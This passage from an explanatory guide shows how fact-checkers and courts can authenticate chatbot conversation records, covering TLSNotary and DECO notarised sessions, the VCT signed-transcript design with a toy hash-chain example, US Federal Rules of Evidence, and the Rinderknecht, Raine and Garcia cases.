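| "It never appeared." | A fake, if the company has complete records and searched them | What did you search to establish that? |
| "We have fixed it." | A real fault, in most cases | Did the system generate this particular answer, or did you act as a precaution? |
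| "The user manipulated the chatbot." | Real words, with a dispute about the cause | Which prompt or instruction do you mean, and may the user publish it? |

If the company doesn't reply before the deadline, the checker has learned nothing about the screenshot. A large company gets many such requests, and finding one conversation and getting permission to discuss it can take longer than a news cycle. The checker can report what they asked and when, and describe the image as unconfirmed, but shouldn't write that the company "did not deny" it.

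## Signed transcripts, notarised sessions and court evidence

A chatbot company can decline to comment on a conversation, and a share link stops working once somebody removes it. Cryptographers have designed two kinds of record that a stranger could check without the company's help: notarised web sessions, in which an outside witness vouches for what a website sent, and signed transcripts, in which the chatbot's provider digitally signs the conversation. Courts accept chat records on older grounds, such as testimony, seized phones and company files.

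### Why a secure connection proves nothing to outsiders

Chatbot sites encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the system behind web addresses that begin with "https". When a browser connects, the server proves its identity and the two sides agree on secret keys. From then on, the sender attaches an authentication tag to each piece of data, which is a short code calculated from the data and the keys. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if somebody on the network has changed even one letter, the tags don't match.

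This lets the user know that only the server could have sent the answer, but it doesn't help anyone else, because the user holds the same keys as the server. Suppose the server sends "I would never stop you." The user can write "I would always stop you", encrypt it with the session keys and calculate a correct tag for it. An expert who receives the keys and the encrypted data will find the forgery as valid as the original. The server's signature at the start of the connection covers only the setup, not the answer.

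TLSNotary, an open-source project that builds notary software, says in *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) that a session someone ran alone is no more convincing than a screenshot. No later calculation can fix this, because the proof needs a second party to take part during the session.

### How a notary witnesses a session

TLSNotary's main method keeps the user from ever holding the complete keys during the session. It works roughly like this:

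1. The user's computer connects to the chatbot's site, but the user and the notary each get only a share of the session keys. They use secure multi-party computation, a technique for calculating a joint result without showing each other their shares.
2. The user writes a request, and the two parties encrypt it together. The site receives an ordinary TLS request.
3. The site sends its encrypted answer. The user and the notary decrypt it together in such a way that only the user can read it. The user can't forge an answer alone, because that would take the notary's share of the keys.
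4. The notary signs an attestation, a statement that the session was genuine. It includes cryptographic commitments, which fix the exact text without revealing it, much like a sealed envelope.
5. The user publishes the attestation with whatever parts of the conversation they want to show, and a mathematical proof that those parts match the commitments.

Anyone can then check the notary's signature and the proof, even years later. They should also check which site the session was with. According to TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*, the notary doesn't learn the site's identity, and the user proves it to the reader afterwards. The 2026 article instead describes an attestation that names the server.

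*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and Malvai, 2019) describes an earlier system that also needs no changes to the website and no special hardware. The user must commit to the encrypted answer before receiving the verifier's share of the key that protects it, because a user who already had the whole key could write a different answer and commit to that. One demonstration lets shoppers prove price discrimination. Like a chatbot's answer, a price shown to a single customer has no public copy to compare it with.

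### Whom the reader still has to trust

A notary and a user who work together can invent a session, and the attestation will pass every check. The cryptography guarantees that the published excerpt matches what the notary signed, but an outsider has to trust that the notary witnessed a real connection. TLSNotary's claim that its protocol has no trust assumptions is right only for a verifier who takes part in the session.

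A newsroom could act as the verifier itself by running the software while the poster opens the conversation. It would then not have to trust the poster or an outside notary. Its readers would have to trust the newsroom, but they already do that when they read its reporting.

If nobody suitable can be online, a checker can require attestations from several independent notaries, for example three out of five, so that a forger would have to corrupt three of them. TLSNotary also has a faster "proxy mode", in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the user and the site. It is safe only if nobody has tampered with the network path between the verifier and the site.

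The notary has to be present in the session, but a user can notarise an old conversation by reopening it. This shows what the provider's server stored when the user reopened the chat, which is about as much as a share link shows, but the attestation survives if the user later deletes the chat. The user could also notarise the page that lists their custom instructions, which ChatGPT's share links omit. The method is least useful for an AI Overview that somebody saw earlier, because there may be no stored copy to open.

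Notarisation doesn't prevent cropping or staging. The software is designed to let users hide parts of a page, and the TLSNotary project acknowledges that readers depend on those redactions being valid. A user could ask a chatbot to write a villain's speech, then hide the request and reveal only the speech. A notary would probably also have vouched for the fake outage notice that attackers displayed on ChatGPT's real domain in May 2026, since the page came from that domain.

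TLSNotary isn't finished. PSE, the Ethereum privacy group that develops it, planned a production-ready version for the second half of 2026. It had paused work on support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of TLS.

### How VCT signs a conversation

Signed transcripts would not need a notary. In the Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT) design by Xing and colleagues, the provider's server and the user's device both sign the record as the conversation grows.

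The design depends on hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The prototype uses SHA-256, which always produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody has found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

VCT treats each question and its answer as one unit and calculates:

hash = Hash(previous hash, question, answer, model settings, uploaded files, time)

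The first unit has no predecessor, so its "previous hash" is all zeros. Every later hash depends on the one before it, which links the units into a chain.

A simplified version shows why an edit breaks the chain. Instead of using SHA-256, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3 and adds the number of letters in the question and answer. It ignores the settings, files and time. In the example, somebody changes "never" to "always" in the second answer.

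| Question and answer | Letters | True fingerprint | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you software?" "Yes." | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| "Can I switch you off?" "I would never stop you." | 34 (35 after the edit) | 3 × 17 + 34 = 85 | 3 × 17 + 35 = 86 |
| "Thank you." "Any time." | 15 | 3 × 85 + 15 = 270 | 3 × 86 + 15 = 273 |

The third unit contains the fingerprint of the second, 85. A checker who recalculates that fingerprint from the edited text gets 86 and knows something is wrong. The forger can replace the stored 85 with 86, but the chain then ends in 273, while the user and the server signed a record that ends in 270. To pass the check, the forger needs new signatures from both.

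The toy function would miss a swap between two words of equal length, such as "never" and "maybe". SHA-256 closes that gap.

A real account has many chains, because every regenerated answer or rewritten prompt starts a new branch. VCT combines them with Merkle trees. It hashes the branches' final hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash is left, the Merkle root. Each conversation gets its own root, and VCT combines these roots into one for the whole account. Changing any word in any conversation changes the account root. To prove that a conversation belongs under the account root, the server only needs to supply the neighbouring hashes on the path up to it, about ten for an account with 1,000 conversations.

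The user and the server sign only the account root and the time. After each exchange, the server calculates the new root, signs it and sends the user's device a proof of what changed. The device checks the proof against the last root it stored and signs if the two are consistent. The server's signature prevents a user from inventing a cruel answer and blaming the company, and the user's signature prevents the company from quietly rewriting an embarrassing one.

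The server can delete a conversation's text, but VCT then replaces the conversation's root with a hash of the old root, the time and a deletion label. The record therefore still shows that the conversation existed.

### Speed and storage

Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on a computer with an Intel Core i7-13700H processor and 32 GB of memory, running each test 50 times. Starting a conversation, adding to it, branching and deleting each averaged about 0.26 to 0.31 milliseconds. Creating a shared excerpt took 0.068 milliseconds and checking one took 0.17.

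These times come from tests on accounts with at most one existing conversation, using artificial text and two-unit excerpts. They exclude the model's computing time, network delays, permanent storage and page rendering. The largest test account had 100 conversations and 500 question-and-answer pairs, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform on a service with hundreds of millions of users. They do make it unlikely that the cryptography itself would slow a chatbot noticeably.

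The added data took up about 190 bytes, or 0.9 per cent of storage, in a configuration with 21 KB of text. Hashes and signatures have a fixed size, so the percentage would be much higher for a conversation of two short lines.

### A signed excerpt can still be cropped

VCT lets a user choose which units of a conversation to share. The server proves to the user's device that these units belong to the signed account. It then arranges them in a new chain, and both sides sign the end of it. The recipient gets the units, the final hash, the time of sharing and the two signatures.

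A recipient can detect that a unit is missing only if it was in the excerpt when the user and the server signed it, although Xing and colleagues write that a recipient can detect any "omission" from the shared content. If the user never selected the first message, the recipient can't tell that it existed. The new chain has no link to unshared messages, and the proofs that connect the excerpt to the account go to the user, not the recipient.

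In the toy example, a user might share only the second exchange. Its fingerprint in the original chain was 85, which includes the 17 from the exchange before it. The new chain starts from zero, so the fingerprint is now 34. Both parties sign 34, and every check succeeds.

A cropped screenshot could therefore become a cropped transcript with two valid signatures, and many readers would trust it more than they should.

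The published design omits each unit's original "previous hash" from the excerpt. Including it would be a small change that helps the recipient notice missing parts and ask for them. A nonzero value in the first unit would show that something came before it, without revealing what, and a mismatch further down would show a gap. Without these hashes, the times stored with the units may still reveal a long gap.

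### A signature covers only what went into it

A staged conversation can pass the same checks even if the user shares every message. VCT's hash covers the question, the answer, uploaded files, the time and the model settings. Those settings must include at least the model's name, its temperature and a nonce. The design has no separate field for custom instructions, saved memories or the company's system prompt.

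Even if a custom instruction produced the answer, the signatures prove that the server recorded those words in reply to that question. They can't reveal the instruction, because the hashed data didn't include it.

A provider could fix this by hashing all the text the model received. If the custom instructions are private, the record could carry only their hash, and the software could display "custom instructions present". The user could still refuse to reveal them, but a reader would know that they existed.

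VCT records the uploaded files and the time of each exchange, which a share link may leave out. Both records depend on an honest server, since VCT signs whatever the server and the user agree on. It cannot check that a particular model produced the answer.

### No signed record from the big chatbots yet

Xing and colleagues say that existing platforms lack signed transcripts, and VCT is only a prototype. Checkers should assume that a conversation from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude has no signature they can verify.

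A signature on a transcript is useful only if the provider publishes the matching public key on its own site and documents what the signature covers. Anyone can generate a key and sign a forgery with it in a few seconds.

### How US courts authenticate a chat

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers a record in an American federal court must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what that side claims. This is a low bar, and it doesn't require cryptographic proof. The other side can still argue that the record is fake, and the jury decides. Rule 902 lists records that need no live witness to authenticate them, in several cases because a qualified person has certified them in writing. The other side gets notice of those certified records and a chance to object.

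| Rule | How it could apply to a chat | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(1): a witness with knowledge | The user testifies to having had the conversation | Whether the witness is honest |
| 901(b)(4): distinctive characteristics | The chat contains details that match messages or places known from other sources | Whether somebody else knew those details |
| 901(b)(9): a process or system | An engineer explains how the provider records conversations accurately | Whether the system worked properly that day |
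| 902(11): a certified business record | The provider certifies that it keeps such logs in its regular business | Whether the log is complete |
| 902(13): certified output of an electronic system | A written certificate replaces the engineer's testimony | Whether the system worked properly that day |
| 902(14): a certified copy of electronic data | An examiner certifies, usually by comparing hashes, that a copy matches the data on a phone | Whether the data on the phone was true |

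Matching hashes show that nobody changed the examiner's copy of a phone after it was made. If the phone contained a screenshot of a page edited with developer tools, the hashes will still match, because the copy accurately reproduces the false screenshot.

The evidence needed to authenticate an exhibit also depends on what a party claims it is. A witness can authenticate a screenshot as a picture of their screen by testifying that it shows what they saw. Proving that ChatGPT wrote the words may take more evidence, such as the provider's log.

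Rule 106 deals with cropping in court, but social media has no equivalent. Under the rule, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require any other part that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time.

### United States v. Rinderknecht

The Palisades Fire killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025. In October that year, federal authorities charged Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, with starting it. *Criminal Complaint by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2025), from ATF, the federal agency that investigates arson, contains an agent's sworn statement. The statement was meant to show probable cause for an arrest, so everything in it was an allegation at that stage.

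According to the agent, Rinderknecht was on the phone to the emergency services at about 12:17 a.m. on 1 January when he asked ChatGPT, "Are you at fault if a fire is lift because of your cigarettes". ChatGPT answered "Yes" and explained. A three-minute screen recording on Rinderknecht's iPhone captured the calls and the question.

This was close to the best possible evidence that he asked the question. Investigators had the recording, and AP's *Mistrial Declared After Jury Deadlocks In Arson Trial* lists OpenAI among the sources of the records that jurors saw. The dispute was about why he asked. The agent inferred that he wanted to create evidence of a more innocent cause. If so, the chat was real but staged for later viewers, and no signature or log could have shown by itself that he staged it.

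The complaint also shows how one chat record can support another. It quotes a November 2024 message to ChatGPT in which Rinderknecht said he had burned a Bible, and a message from that August in which he told a relative the same thing. Rule 901 allows distinctive details like this to be used to authenticate a message, though the match doesn't prove that he burned a Bible.

Even careful documents copy chats imperfectly. The agent quotes the cigarette question twice, once ending with a full stop and once with a question mark. AP reports that Rinderknecht asked it during a pause in filming the firefighters, but the agent dates those videos to about 1:02 a.m., some 45 minutes after the question. The exhibit itself is the place to check the exact wording or timing.

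At the first trial, in June 2026, an agent who had helped retrieve the records testified that Rinderknecht had repeatedly asked for pictures of a burning and flooded city. He had also cursed at the chatbot when it told him the scenes were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* reports that Judge Anne Hwang told jurors his ChatGPT records and internet searches were not evidence of the central arson claims. Even genuine records therefore could not be used to prove who lit the fire.

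That jury couldn't agree, and ten of its twelve members favoured acquittal. A second jury convicted him on 20 November 2026 of arson and of destroying property by means of fire. IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* reports that prosecutors relied more on location data and fire experts this time, though they still argued that the ChatGPT question was part of an alibi he was building.

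The jury found that Rinderknecht started the fire. The verdict doesn't show what the jurors made of the chat, because they could have convicted him without accepting that explanation. One juror told CBS News that he had spent almost two days going over the evidence before he was sure, but the report, *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case*, doesn't identify which part persuaded him.

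### Raine v. OpenAI and Garcia v. Character Technologies

In these two civil cases, the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot's words caused harm. Xing and colleagues write that the plaintiffs submitted complete conversation records as evidence of defective products and failures to warn. They add that the authenticity of such records depends on seized devices, trust in the platform's logs or later admissions rather than cryptography.

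Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November and said that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It filed fuller transcripts under seal, so the public could read the family's quotations but not the transcripts. The federal rules of evidence don't apply in state court, but California's test for authenticating a document is similar.

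Neither the complaint nor the response is a court finding. OpenAI's objection narrows the dispute, though, because the company says that context is missing, not that somebody invented the words.

The parties in *Garcia* disputed who had written some of a chatbot's replies. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, and she alleged that the product had drawn him into a harmful relationship with a chatbot. Character.AI let users edit a character's replies, and the company said that Sewell had rewritten some of them, including the most sexually graphic ones.

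This was only the company's claim. Settling it would take more than a screenshot, such as a log that stored the original reply and each edit separately, or a signed transcript that kept the edit as a new branch.

In May 2025, the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a case, so the ruling didn't establish who wrote any message. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.
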